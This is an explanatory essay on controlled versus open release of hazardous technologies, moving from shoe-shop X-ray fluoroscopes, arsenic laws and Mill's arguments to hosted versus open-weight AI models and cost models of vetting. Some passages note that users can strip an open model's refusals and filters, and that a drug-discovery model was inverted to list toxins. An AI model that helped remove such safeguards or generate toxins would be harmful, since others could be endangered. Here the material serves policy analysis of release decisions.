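# Controlled and indiscriminate release of hazardous technologies

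## What is the difference between controlled and indiscriminate release?

Controlled release means making a technology available under conditions on who may use it, for what, or under whose supervision, while keeping some power to withdraw it. Indiscriminate release means making it available to anyone, with no check on the user and no power to withdraw it. Governments have long put conditions on access to medicines, vehicles, explosives and sources of radiation. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice with their models. Some let people use a model only on the developer's computers, while others publish it for anyone to download.

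X-rays make a good first case because they reached the public through controlled release in hospitals and indiscriminate release in shoe shops during the same decades.

### X-rays in the hospital and in the shoe shop

In a hospital, a trained person decides whether an X-ray is worth its risk. In the late 1950s, a member of the British Parliament asked about X-raying expectant mothers. The health minister answered that the doctor should weigh the danger against the medical value in each case, according to *X-ray examinations expectant mothers* in Hansard, the official record of debates. The law later came to require this judgement, and British hospitals must keep written rules, train their staff and justify exposures by their net benefit to the patient. *The Use of Fluoroscan in Hand Clinic During the Covid Pandemic* notes that a breach is a criminal offence.

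Shoe shops used X-rays with none of these controls. Jacob Lowe, a Boston physician, built a fluoroscope, a device that shows a live X-ray image on a screen, to examine injured soldiers without taking off their boots. In 1920 he showed a version for shops at a shoe retailers' convention. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from a health physics museum in the United States, describes how customers put their feet into an opening at the bottom of a wooden cabinet, directly above the X-ray tube, with a millimetre of aluminium in between. The child, the parent and the shop assistant then watched the toes through three viewing ports, usually for 20 seconds. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000 in Canada. One advertisement promised an accurate fitting even from a "Saturday extra" with a few weeks on the job.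 In its installation directions, however, the manufacturer did say that customers who wanted a bone condition diagnosed should go to a doctor.

Data on the machines' emissions in shops first appeared in the late 1940s, according to Wisconsin 101's *The Rise and Fall of Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscopes*. By then the American Standards Association had set a limit for the feet of 2 roentgens, the unit of X-ray exposure then in use, per five seconds, or 8 roentgens over a 20-second viewing. Surveys collected by ORAU found 7 to 14 roentgens per viewing, and more than 60 per cent of the inspected machines exceeded the limit. Charles Williams of Harvard measured rates of up to 5.8 roentgens a second, which would give the feet 116 roentgens in a 20-second viewing. Radiation also leaked into the shop, where a person in the waiting chairs could receive the permissible daily dose within an hour, according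 to a history by Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter quoted in The Road Home's *Forty years of x-ray vision in Port Angeles, WA* (2018).

Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids* reports that millions of children and adults looked into shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. According to The Henry Ford's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* (2025), salespeople often recommended X-raying a growing child's feet every year or even every quarter. The documented injuries, however, were to people who worked with the machines. ORAU describes a saleswoman who developed dermatitis of the hands after using one 10 to 20 times a day for ten years, and a shoe model who lost a leg to a radiation burn. It knows of no reported injury to a customer. That is weak evidence of safety, since a cancer can take decades to appear and nobody could have traced it to a shoe fitting in childhood.

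Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes disappeared slowly, and only partly because of bans. Pennsylvania banned them in 1957. By 1970, 33 states had banned them and the other 17 had restricted them, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historian cited in AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017). Wisconsin 101 counts 34 state bans by 1960, but argues that the machines were already disappearing because they had begun to put customers off. ORAU also cites pressure from insurance companies.

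Britain first tried to control X-ray machines in shops by agreement. From July 1958, manufacturers and retailers accepted safety requirements for new machines and had five years to modify old ones (Hansard, 1959). The home secretary, R. A. Butler, defended the delay by saying that harm even from unmodified machines was "remote" (Hansard, *Shops X-ray apparatus*). The Home Office also required a notice on each machine advising customers not to have more than twelve exposures a year. National Museums Scotland, which owns one of the machines, points out that there was no official record of who had used one and when, so nobody really enforced the limit. British shops stopped using the machines during the 1970s.

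Hospital control also had failures. Mackenzie, in *Breast Cancer Following Multiple Fluoroscopies*, described 40 women who developed breast cancer after doctors repeatedly used fluoroscopes during their treatment for tuberculosis. One woman had more than 200 sessions in four years. The doctors were licensed and had a serious medical purpose, but they lacked later doctors' knowledge of the long-term risk. Better knowledge did not end the problem. By the time *Protecting patients by training physicians in fluoroscopic radiation management* was published, the FDA had documented about 50 radiation burns from medical fluoroscopy. Qualified users are more likely to make sensible decisions, but their qualifications do not guarantee it.

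### What a restriction can act on

The attempts to deal with the shoe-shop machines acted on four different things.

- **The product.** The American dose limit and the British modifications left the shop assistant in charge and tried to make the machine safer.
- **The user.** Washington, D.C. allowed only licensed operators to run the machines, and Massachusetts later required a physician. These are user-based restrictions: access depends on a person's identity, competence or purpose.
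- **The use.** In 1956 Britain's Medical Research Council advised that shoe X-rays were undesirable except for special orthopaedic purposes, as a member of Parliament reminded the government in Hansard (1957).
- **The timing.** Britain gave owners until 1963 to modify old machines. The more valuable delay would have come at the start, in 1920, with a few machines in a few shops until somebody had measured the dose.

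The levers overlap in practice. For example, an orthopaedic exception restricts the use, but it also requires a doctor to judge which feet qualify.

Restrictions also differ in strength. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form of control | What stands between the person and the technology | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing; the user reads it and decides | The label on a bottle of bleach |
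| Age limit | Proof of age | Buying alcohol |
| Training | A completed course | A dive shop that fills air tanks only for certified divers |
| Licence | A test, and an authority that can revoke the permission | Driving a car |
| Intermediary | A qualified person who decides case by case | Antibiotics on a doctor's prescription |
| Vetting | A check of the person's identity, record, competence or purpose | The background check before a US gun dealer completes a sale |
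| Supervised use on the owner's premises | The owner, who keeps the technology and can stop the session | A go-kart track where staff can cut the engine |
| Ban | The law, for everyone | Metal-tipped lawn darts in the United States |

The order is only rough, because much depends on how an authority sets the conditions. Washington's rule required a medical operator's licence to use shoe-shop X-rays. TIME's *Medicine* reported that no shoe-shop clerk could qualify for one, so the rule effectively banned the practice. Conversely, a vetting scheme that approves every applicant would be little more than a form to fill in.

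There is a larger difference near the bottom of the table, between controls on who can obtain a technology and supervised use. Age limits, prescriptions and background checks apply before the technology changes hands. After that, the buyer can lend, sell or lose it, and the seller may never find out. The passing of a restricted technology from approved users to others is called diversion. Supervised use makes diversion much harder because the customer never takes the technology home; the kart, for example, goes back to the garage at the end of the day. It also lets the owner change the rules during use.

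### People who do not understand, and people who do not know how

A shoe-shop assistant who put her hand into the X-ray beam was an uninformed user, a person who does not understand a hazard and may cause harm by accident. One viewing gave far less radiation than it takes to redden skin, so she would have seen no sign in the shop that she was doing harm.

A professional qualification is no guarantee against this. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) told fellow dentists that he had bought the best machine he could find and asked about protection. He was repeatedly told that he needed no lead screen beyond the glass around the tube. He trusted the people who made and sold the machine, and then a rash broke out on his fingers. He knew how to operate the machine but had not been given an accurate account of its dangers.

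An unskilled user is someone who lacks the expertise to cause a given harm unaided, whatever their intentions. Most unskilled users are harmless because they do not want to hurt anyone. The worry is about the few who do and are held back only by a lack of ability. A technology that supplies the missing ability gives them uplift, meaning it lets them do more than other available tools already allow.

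The distinction between accidents and deliberate misuse matters because explaining how a hazard arises helps people avoid accidents but can also help someone cause the harm on purpose. A bleach label that names the products not to mix with it protects thousands of people cleaning their bathrooms, but in principle it could also inform a poisoner. Hardly anyone would remove the warning, since the fact is common knowledge and printing it gives a poisoner almost no extra help.

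Chemical plants are a harder case. US companies that handle dangerous chemicals file risk management plans, which include estimates of how far a toxic cloud or a blast would travel in an accident. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, public access to the plans improves accident prevention and emergency response. The estimates matter to families living next to a plant, but they could also help an attacker find the plant where a leak would hurt the most people.

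The United States chose supervised use of paper copies. EPA and the Department of Justice jointly issued the rule in the Federal Register's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), and the current text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, calls for paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show photo identification and may take notes but not copy the documents, and EPA limits each person to ten facilities a month. The limit hardly affects neighbours, who need the file on only one or two plants, but it would badly slow anyone trying to rank every plant in the country.

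A control that suits one danger can therefore be useless against the other, or make it worse. A training course would have helped the shoe-shop assistant, but it would also teach a would-be attacker. A criminal record check could stop some attackers, but it would not have screened out untrained shoe-shop assistants. A skilled person with bad intentions can pass any test of competence, so a rule meant to stop that person has to be based on purpose or record.

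### What an AI developer keeps and what it gives up

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run and alter the model. Most of the argument about releasing AI is over who gets a copy.

With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and nobody outside the developer has a copy. Users send requests over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software use the model. The developer also adds safeguards, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by using separate filters to block requests or answers.

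This arrangement leaves the developer with four powers. The developer can monitor use by keeping records and looking for suspicious patterns. It can refuse a request or a customer. It can correct a fault for all of the model's users at once. It can also withdraw access from one account or switch the model off for everybody. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a similar list and argue that a developer loses each power over any copy that somebody downloads.

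An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The developer can still test the model before release and train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filters and remove the refusals with further training. The developer cannot see what these users ask the model. It can publish a corrected version, but users can ignore it, and the developer cannot delete the old one from their machines. The same features let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to an outside company, or let a researcher examine the model's workings directly, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether releasing open weights counts as indiscriminate release.

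A hosted chatbot open to anybody with an email address hardly checks its users, but it still counts as controlled because the company can watch what happens and step in. That helps only if somebody is watching. Some developers also vet users through trusted access programmes, which give approved users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

Most releases fall between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one published with no conditions. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, sets out seven levels of access: fully closed, publication of a paper only, an API that answers queries, a modular API, downloads for approved applicants, downloads for anyone, and fully open access. Toh and Jain would make the level depend on the model, with open weights for modest systems used in teaching, and access to the most capable systems vetted and recorded. Licence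 terms can also restrict how people use a model after they download it. Meta let people download its Llama 2 model but required very large companies to obtain a separate licence, and barred users from training other models on it. To enforce these conditions, Meta would have to discover a breach and then go to court.

Some of the middle levels are less stable than others. In February 2023 Meta began vetting researchers case by case and offering those it approved a download of the first LLaMA model. Brammer recounts that the weights leaked onto the internet one week after Meta began taking requests, so anybody could get a copy without approval. A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but withdrawing published weights is much harder. Even the shoe-shop machines, which were heavy cabinets in shops with street addresses, took decades to get rid of.

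## When is it right to deny people a technology because of who they are or what they know?

A user-based restriction always stops some people who would have done no harm, so it needs a justification they could accept. The philosopher John Stuart Mill looked for one in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), using the sale of poisons as one of his main examples. Victorians used arsenic to kill rats, dip sheep and treat skin disease, but a few used it to murder relatives.

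### Mill's bridge and Mill's poisons

Mill starts from the principle that people are answerable to society for conduct that harms others, but not for conduct that affects only themselves, although others may advise them against it.

Mill then imagines someone about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may grab him and turn him back. Mill argues that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so the official should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

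Ignorance therefore justifies only a short interruption. The traveller is an uninformed user who lacks only a sentence of information, and once he has heard it, the official has no right to keep stopping him.

Mill applies the same reasoning to warning labels. The state may require one because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a substance is poisonous, and the label leaves the choice with him. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase to protect the buyer would replace his judgement with the doctor's, which the bridge example rules out for a competent adult. Requiring one to protect other people would be legitimate in principle, but Mill objects that it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for honest uses, such as killing rats in a barn.

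Murder is a risk to others, so here Mill does accept a rule that every buyer must follow. He takes it from Jeremy Bentham. *The Background to Bentham on Evidence* (2009) notes that Mill had edited Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* and published it in 1827. Bentham used the term "preappointed evidence" for evidence that the law makes people create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as signatures and witnesses on a contract. For poisons, the seller would ask what the buyer wanted the poison for and record the answer, along with the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what he sold and how much. If there was no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. These rules would still let honest buyers get poison, while creating evidence that could be used against a murderer.

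According to *Jeremy Bentham on Drugs* (Cote and Hathaway, 2024), Bentham compared restraints on selling poisons to bans on murderous weapons. He also observed that the best instruments do the most harm when people misuse them, and that effective medicines can be turned into poisons. Technologies that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are now called dual-use. Mill worried that efforts to prevent crime could restrict freedom too much, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier.

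Mill never addressed whether the state may restrict poisons to prevent suicide, as the entry *John Stuart Mill* in *The Ethics of Suicide* points out. Some people bought poison to kill themselves, and a register of sales does little to deter buyers who don't fear the police.

Britain had already tried something close to Mill's register. Until 1851 anyone could buy arsenic, and one magazine described a little girl in a country shop ordering two ounces with the tea, currants and red herrings. Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, describes how the 1851 Arsenic Act required both buyer and seller to sign a book. A buyer the seller didn't know had to bring a witness who knew them both. Sellers also had to mix small quantities with soot or indigo, unless the buyer said this would make the arsenic useless for his purpose.

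The government kept the parliamentary debate short to avoid giving people ideas. It left other poisons out of the Act partly because it thought it could "debar the ignorant" from arsenic but could not easily stop a knowledgeable poisoner from using another poison.

The register was only useful if shopkeepers kept it. About twelve years later, the toxicologist Alfred Taylor called the Act "a dead letter" for public safety and reported that grocers were still selling uncoloured arsenic for a penny or two an ounce. Bartrip blames much of the failure on ineffective enforcement.

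Arsenic also shows how hard it can be to separate risks to oneself from risks to others. Bartrip begins with a twenty-month-old boy who found a cupboard open for a few seconds and ate a fatal amount of mouse poison. His mother knew what was in the box. A label helps the person who reads it but may not protect others in the household.

### Who should decide about a risk to yourself?

Prescription medicines are the most familiar example of a technology that requires a gatekeeper's approval and whose risks fall mainly on the user. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares two diabetics. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather try diet and exercise, and the doctor may not inject her against her will. Danny's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but he would rather take insulin, which he cannot legally get. Both are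 making medically inadvisable choices about their own bodies, but the law protects only Debbie's right to do so.

Flanigan argues that the reasons for letting Debbie refuse also support letting Danny buy. One is that patients do better overall when they make their own decisions, a claim she bases partly on the economist Sam Peltzman's finding that prescription laws did not reduce deaths from poisoning. Another is that, although doctors are experts on health, patients know how health fits with everything else they care about. A student without attention deficit disorder may decide that the stimulant Adderall is worth the risk, and surgeons already perform cosmetic operations that have no medical benefit.

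Her strongest reason is that competent adults have authority over their own bodies, whether or not they choose well. She argues that a doctor who may not force a treatment on them should not be able to veto one they want.

Under her proposal, buyers of dangerous drugs would normally talk to a pharmacist or doctor first, though they could opt out and perhaps give up the right to sue. Companies would still face prosecution for selling contaminated drugs or hiding known risks. The scheme is close to Mill's in that it keeps the warning but doesn't require a certificate.

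One reply is that a right to refuse something does not usually include a right to get it. Flanigan concedes this in general, but thinks that in medicine the reasons for informed consent also support a right to obtain drugs. *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022) argues that accepting informed consent is consistent with rejecting a right to self-medicate. Medical research already treats refusal and access differently. Nobody may force a person into a risky trial, but an ethics committee can stop a willing volunteer from joining a pointless one. This makes prescription laws compatible with informed consent, but they still need their own justification.

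Mill's exception for people who cannot reflect properly may apply to addicts. Flanigan cites work by Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu arguing that addicts can still consent, since most will turn down their drug if the incentive is strong enough. She also suggests that people could add themselves to a list of barred buyers, as some gamblers do at casinos. I doubt that either point adequately addresses the problem of addiction.

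A person who responds to a large reward may still, on most days, make a choice he regrets. A list protects only those who join it in time, and a patient starting a painkiller may not yet know that it will become a problem.

Poor information affects far more people. A label can warn that a substance is poisonous, but it can't show whether a dose of insulin is safe, because that depends on the patient's blood sugar, meals and other medicines. *Is Visiting the Pharmacy Like Voting at the Poll?* (2022) argues that Flanigan's claim that patients know best requires them to be competent, while her case for a constitutional right to self-medicate assumes that the same people are incompetent voters. If so, her conclusion would have to rest on rights alone.

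According to the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly's review of Jessica Flanigan's *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), Flanigan responds to the complaint that patients know too little by saying that they may be ignorant partly because they trust the system to do the checking. Patients might learn more in the long run if they had to check for themselves, but that would do little for the first ones who had to learn. A compulsory conversation with a pharmacist seems easier to defend than either a doctor's veto or no check at all, because it takes a few minutes and the patient still decides.

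Flanigan allows exceptions to prevent harm to others. She accepts limits on antibiotics because their use can breed resistant bacteria that infect other people, and Anomaly reports that she supports compulsory vaccination for similar reasons. He also suggests a broader argument that regulators could make. Building codes and traffic laws lead to some deaths while preventing others, but people have reason to accept them in advance if they benefit most people most of the time. Prescription rules might be justified in the same way, but their defenders would need evidence of the benefit.

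The same division applies to AI models. An adult who asks a chatbot about the risks of a long fast would mostly be risking his own health, and giving him good information respects his right to decide. That right does not entitle him to a model's help in attacking a hospital's computers, which would endanger other people.

### What the supplier owes

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would let drug companies decide which medicines need a prescription and hold them liable if they market drugs in harmful ways. Courts would then have to decide how a careful supplier behaves. American courts have already developed several doctrines on this for products such as cars, guns, medicines and chemicals. The details vary between states, and it is unsettled how far they apply to AI models.

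The legal doctrine of negligent entrustment makes a person liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone unfit to use it. The classic example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, contains the standard statement of the doctrine. The rule covers a supplier who knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the thing in an unreasonably dangerous way because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise".

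In 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. The shop soon sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. In Delana v. CED Sales (2016), the Missouri Supreme Court allowed Delana's negligent entrustment claim to proceed. Unlike in an ordinary sale, the shop had specific information about the customer.

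"Reason to know" requires a supplier to draw the obvious conclusion from what he has seen or heard, but it imposes no general duty to investigate, so a hardware shop does not have to interview everyone who buys an axe.

If negligent entrustment were the only duty, AI developers would, oddly, be safer from lawsuits the less they knew about their users. A developer that hosts its model may see a user asking how to poison a water supply, and from then on it has reason to know that the user is dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights never finds out who its users are, so a victim could rarely show that the developer had reason to distrust one of them.

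Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company can usually fulfil its duty to warn by giving full information to the doctor, who understands it and knows the patient, instead of warning each patient directly. The doctrine assumes that a doctor has considered the patient's case. In Reyes v. Wyeth (1974), a baby developed polio after a nurse gave her an oral vaccine at a Texas clinic. No doctor had made an individual decision about her, and a federal appeals court held the manufacturer responsible for failing to get a warning to the family.

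The sophisticated user doctrine removes the duty to warn people about dangers already known in their trade. In Johnson v. American Standard (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said that his work on refrigerant lines had exposed him to phosgene, a toxic gas that forms when the refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because a technician with his training should have known of the danger, whether or not he did. This rule is hard on a professional with a gap in his knowledge. The doctrine would have been less help to the people who sold Eller, the dentist, his X-ray machine, because they had misinformed him about the danger.

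Both doctrines are about accidents. Even a perfect warning does nothing for the victims of a buyer who wants to hurt them.

### When a release is reckless

A supplier can also endanger the public without knowing anything about particular users. The most useful legal idea for such cases is recklessness, which the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for state criminal laws, defines as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent rather than reckless.

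Whether a risk is justifiable depends on the reason for taking it. If an operation is a patient's only chance of survival, a surgeon may attempt it even though it will probably kill the patient. A man who fires a rifle at a passing train for fun is reckless even if he will probably miss everyone.

The definition does not depend on the number of users. Giving a sample of a deadly virus to one untrained friend would be reckless. Letting anyone download a small translation model is the broadest release possible, but it is not reckless without evidence of serious danger.

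Releasing an AI model is reckless in this sense only if the developer is aware of a serious risk to others, perhaps from its own tests, and has no good enough reason to take it. The risk must come from the release itself, and a model that only repeats what is in any library adds little. A good reason is hard to find if hosted access or a few months' delay would have kept most of the benefits. Publishing the weights makes a mistake more serious because the developer cannot take them back.

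If ten million people download a model, the developer can be practically certain that some of them want to hurt somebody, even if it can't identify them. It would have to run tests to find out how much the model would help these people, and it might prefer not to. A company that never thought of the danger would be at most negligent, but one that skips a test because it fears the result has already noticed the risk.

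The makers of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes would have moved towards recklessness over time. In 1920 nobody had published measurements from the shops, so selling the machines may have been no worse than careless. By the 1950s, a manufacturer that had read the surveys and kept selling the same design would have had a much weaker excuse.

### Hard cases

A self-taught programmer may find security flaws as well as any professional but have no degree or employer. If a tool could hurt only her, then by Mill's argument the supplier should warn her and let her have it. If it could hurt others, the supplier will want to know whether she is competent and whether anyone could trace her if something went wrong, and a credential is rough evidence of both. Refusing her is defensible when checking those things directly would cost too much, but she should have another way to qualify, such as a test or a reference.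 Under the Arsenic Act, for example, a stranger could buy arsenic by bringing a suitable witness.

Rules that restrict a technology based on what people know can easily end up discriminating by class. Jonathan Toogood, the doctor who started the medical campaign for the Arsenic Act, complained about sales to "illiterate persons". Bartrip suggests that the bill would have regulated working people's purchases but largely not those of richer people. He also argues that doctors and pharmacists "hijacked" the issue to win status and business for their professions. Mill objected to a similar attitude in pub licensing. He accepted that publicans should be respectable, but thought that limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation treated workers as children.

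A credential can also give a dangerous person access. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients, mostly with diamorphine, an opioid that he could obtain because he was a doctor. A test of competence would not have stopped him, but acting on his record might have, since a court had convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions for another opioid to feed his own addiction. Mill was willing to act on a person's record in *On Liberty*, where he says that someone convicted of violence while drunk could face a special legal restriction, with a penalty for getting drunk again. Suppliers should also act on warning signs such as threats, even when the customer is qualified.

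Group membership is usually much weaker evidence than a person's own record. The Earl of Carlisle, who introduced the Arsenic Bill, wanted to allow sales only to adult men. UK Parliament's *HL Deb 24 March 1851 vol 115 cc422-4* records that he cited several "deplorable accidents" after people sent young children and female servants to buy arsenic. Mill protested in a letter to the home secretary. He took the clause as a claim that women were likely to be murderers, and pointed out that men outnumbered women in the criminal records by four to one. If the last few murderers had been red-haired men, he wrote, Parliament might as well have barred red-haired men from buying weapons. Parliament dropped the restriction on women and kept the age limit.

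Mill did not quite answer Carlisle, who was talking about accidents, but accidents were not a good reason for the rule either. If servants did not know what they were carrying, a label or a coloured powder would help all of them, including the men.

Denying people a technology because of their nationality, as a 2026 ban on foreign users did in AI, is sometimes easier to defend. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A foreign government could obtain the technology through its citizen, and American courts cannot easily reach someone who has gone home. These are serious reasons to require a licence for missile technology, but poor evidence that a particular foreign student means harm. A blanket ban would exclude that student and still admit an American who did mean harm. With individual licences,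 the student could at least apply.

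## How can the harm prevented be weighed against the benefits lost?

Licensing students one at a time would still turn away some harmless applicants and approve a few dangerous ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of each apply, what the harmless applicants lose, and how much damage the dangerous ones could do.

### Restricting a technology or punishing its misuse

Almost any measure that hinders misuse also hinders legitimate use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The paper uses "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, so its analysis leaves out accidents.

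Governments and companies can step in at different points. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim, perhaps posing as a colleague. An AI developer could try to stop its model from writing such messages, which would restrict a capability. An email provider could instead filter the messages out, or the police could arrest the sender.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late, because more facts are known by then. A phishing message can look much like a marketing email, and a question about breaking into a network may come from a thief or from someone whose job is to protect it. The developer often sees only the request, while the email provider can also see that the sender's address differs by one letter from the address of the victim's boss. Most countries similarly let shops sell kitchen knives to almost any adult and punish people who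 use them to stab someone.

One view is that a restriction on capabilities is easier to justify under three conditions. The first is that defence and punishment work badly. A city can do little to protect itself from a nuclear weapon, for example, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading. The second is that the harm is very large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits. DeepNude, an app that made clothed people in photographs appear naked, had so little legitimate value that society would lose almost nothing without it. The third is that a targeted measure can stop misuse while leaving most legitimate use alone.

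AI-designed poisons meet these conditions fairly well. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally penalised toxic molecules and changed it to favour them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting such models, blocking highly toxic results, and letting researchers who need those results apply for approval. But the 2021 researchers used public data and software, so other people could build their own version. Screening the orders placed with companies that synthesise chemicals would probably do more good.

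Anderljung and Hazell compare measures by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse that a measure prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. (Their verbal definition inverts this ratio, but their formula is correct.) If the product is more than 1, the measure prevents more harm than benefit.

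For example, suppose a technology does $1 of harm for every $5 of benefit. A filter that stops 60 per cent of the misuse and 10 per cent of the legitimate use has a targetedness ratio of 6. Multiplying this by the harm-to-benefit ratio of one fifth gives 1.2. Because the result is above 1, the filter prevents more harm than it sacrifices in benefits, and is worth having if it is cheap to run. Anderljung and Hazell don't estimate the ratios for any real measure, and list doing so as a task for future research.

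### A simple model of vetting

The same reasoning applies to vetting, once we add the cost of the checks. The model needs eight quantities:

- **N** people apply, and a share **p** of them mean harm.
- Vetting admits a share **t** of the legitimate applicants and a share **f** of the malicious ones, and costs **c** per applicant.
- Each legitimate user gains a benefit **b** from access.
- A successful misuse does harm **H**, and access raises a malicious user's chance of success by **d**.

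Vetting is better than open release when

Np(1 − f)dH > N(1 − p)(1 − t)b + Nc

The harm prevented is the number of malicious applicants turned away, multiplied by the extra harm each would be expected to cause with access. This can be weighed against the benefit lost by the legitimate applicants turned away, plus the cost of checking everybody.

Suppose a million people apply for access and ten of them, or one in 100,000, intend harm. Vetting admits 90 per cent of the legitimate applicants and 10 per cent of the malicious ones. Access is worth $1,000 to a legitimate user, and each check costs $20.

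Vetting then stops nine malicious applicants and turns away about 100,000 legitimate ones. The lost benefits are about $100 million and the checks cost $20 million. That total is $13.3 million per malicious applicant stopped, so vetting is worthwhile only if access adds more than that in expected harm per malicious user (dH). If access raises the chance of success by one percentage point, a successful misuse would have to do more than $1.3 billion of damage to justify vetting. Few crimes do that much, although the White House estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion.

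The answer changes a lot with the quality of the vetting and the number of malicious applicants.

| Change to the example | Malicious applicants stopped | Cost of vetting, including lost benefits | Vetting pays if dH exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | $120 million | $13.3 million |
| Vetting admits 99% of legitimate applicants | 9 | $30 million | $3.3 million |
| Vetting admits half of malicious applicants | 5 | $120 million | $24 million |
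| One applicant in 10,000 is malicious | 90 | $120 million | $1.3 million |

Also catching the tenth malicious applicant would lower the threshold only to $12 million. Wrongly rejecting fewer people would lower it much more, so a developer might do better to spend money on appeals than on a stricter test. The share of malicious applicants is harder to deal with, because nobody knows it precisely and a tenfold error changes the threshold about tenfold.

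The benefit b should also include benefits to other people. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting academics' access would make it harder for society to understand a model's limitations. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault helps everyone who uses the model.

Finally, the model assumes that approved users keep the technology to themselves. If it leaks, as the first LLaMA language model did, the developer has spent money on checks that prevent almost no harm.

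### What could people already do?

A malicious applicant may have other ways to cause the same harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that debates about open-weight models should focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing technologies make possible.

One paper recommends starting with a specific threat, then working out how much of it already exists and how well current defences work. Only then can an analyst estimate how much an AI model adds to the threat and how easily defenders could adapt. Of the seven misuse studies the paper examined, six left out part of this analysis.

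Marginal risk can differ greatly between threats. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without editing skills make them, and users could easily get round any safeguards. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because attackers and defenders already had tools for this. AI models have since become far better at finding flaws, so that estimate is out of date.

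If an equally good tool is free to download, d falls to about zero and vetting prevents almost no deliberate harm, though the checks still cost $20 million. But b falls too, because legitimate applicants who fail the check can also use the free tool.

A free partial substitute only modestly raises the level of harm at which vetting becomes worthwhile, unless it is nearly as good as the new tool. Suppose the substitute gives both legitimate and malicious users half of what the new tool would give them. For vetting to be worthwhile, the expected harm per malicious user from the new tool, measured against having neither tool, must then reach $15.6 million, up from $13.3 million with no substitute. If the substitute is 90 per cent as good, the threshold rises to $33 million.

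The increase in risk has to be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million adds much less risk than one that raises it from 10 to 30 per cent, though both triple it.

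To estimate these numbers, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk without AI, based on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much AI adds. Researchers can also run trials that compare people working with and without a model. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

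The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes risk measured against a world without modern AI from risk measured against the riskiest models already available. Suppose a developer accepts any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point over the riskiest existing model. Ten successive releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, but together they would add nine points.

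European transport rules use a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that mature industries usually have a stable baseline, whereas AI developers' baselines keep shifting. A shifting baseline is a particular problem for open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk becomes too high.

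*Marginal Risk is BS* goes further and objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risks. This objection seems right about governments but less so about individual developers. A developer that withholds a copy of a freely available tool protects hardly anyone from deliberate misuse. A government can set rules for many developers at once, so it should compare a world with all their releases to a world with none.

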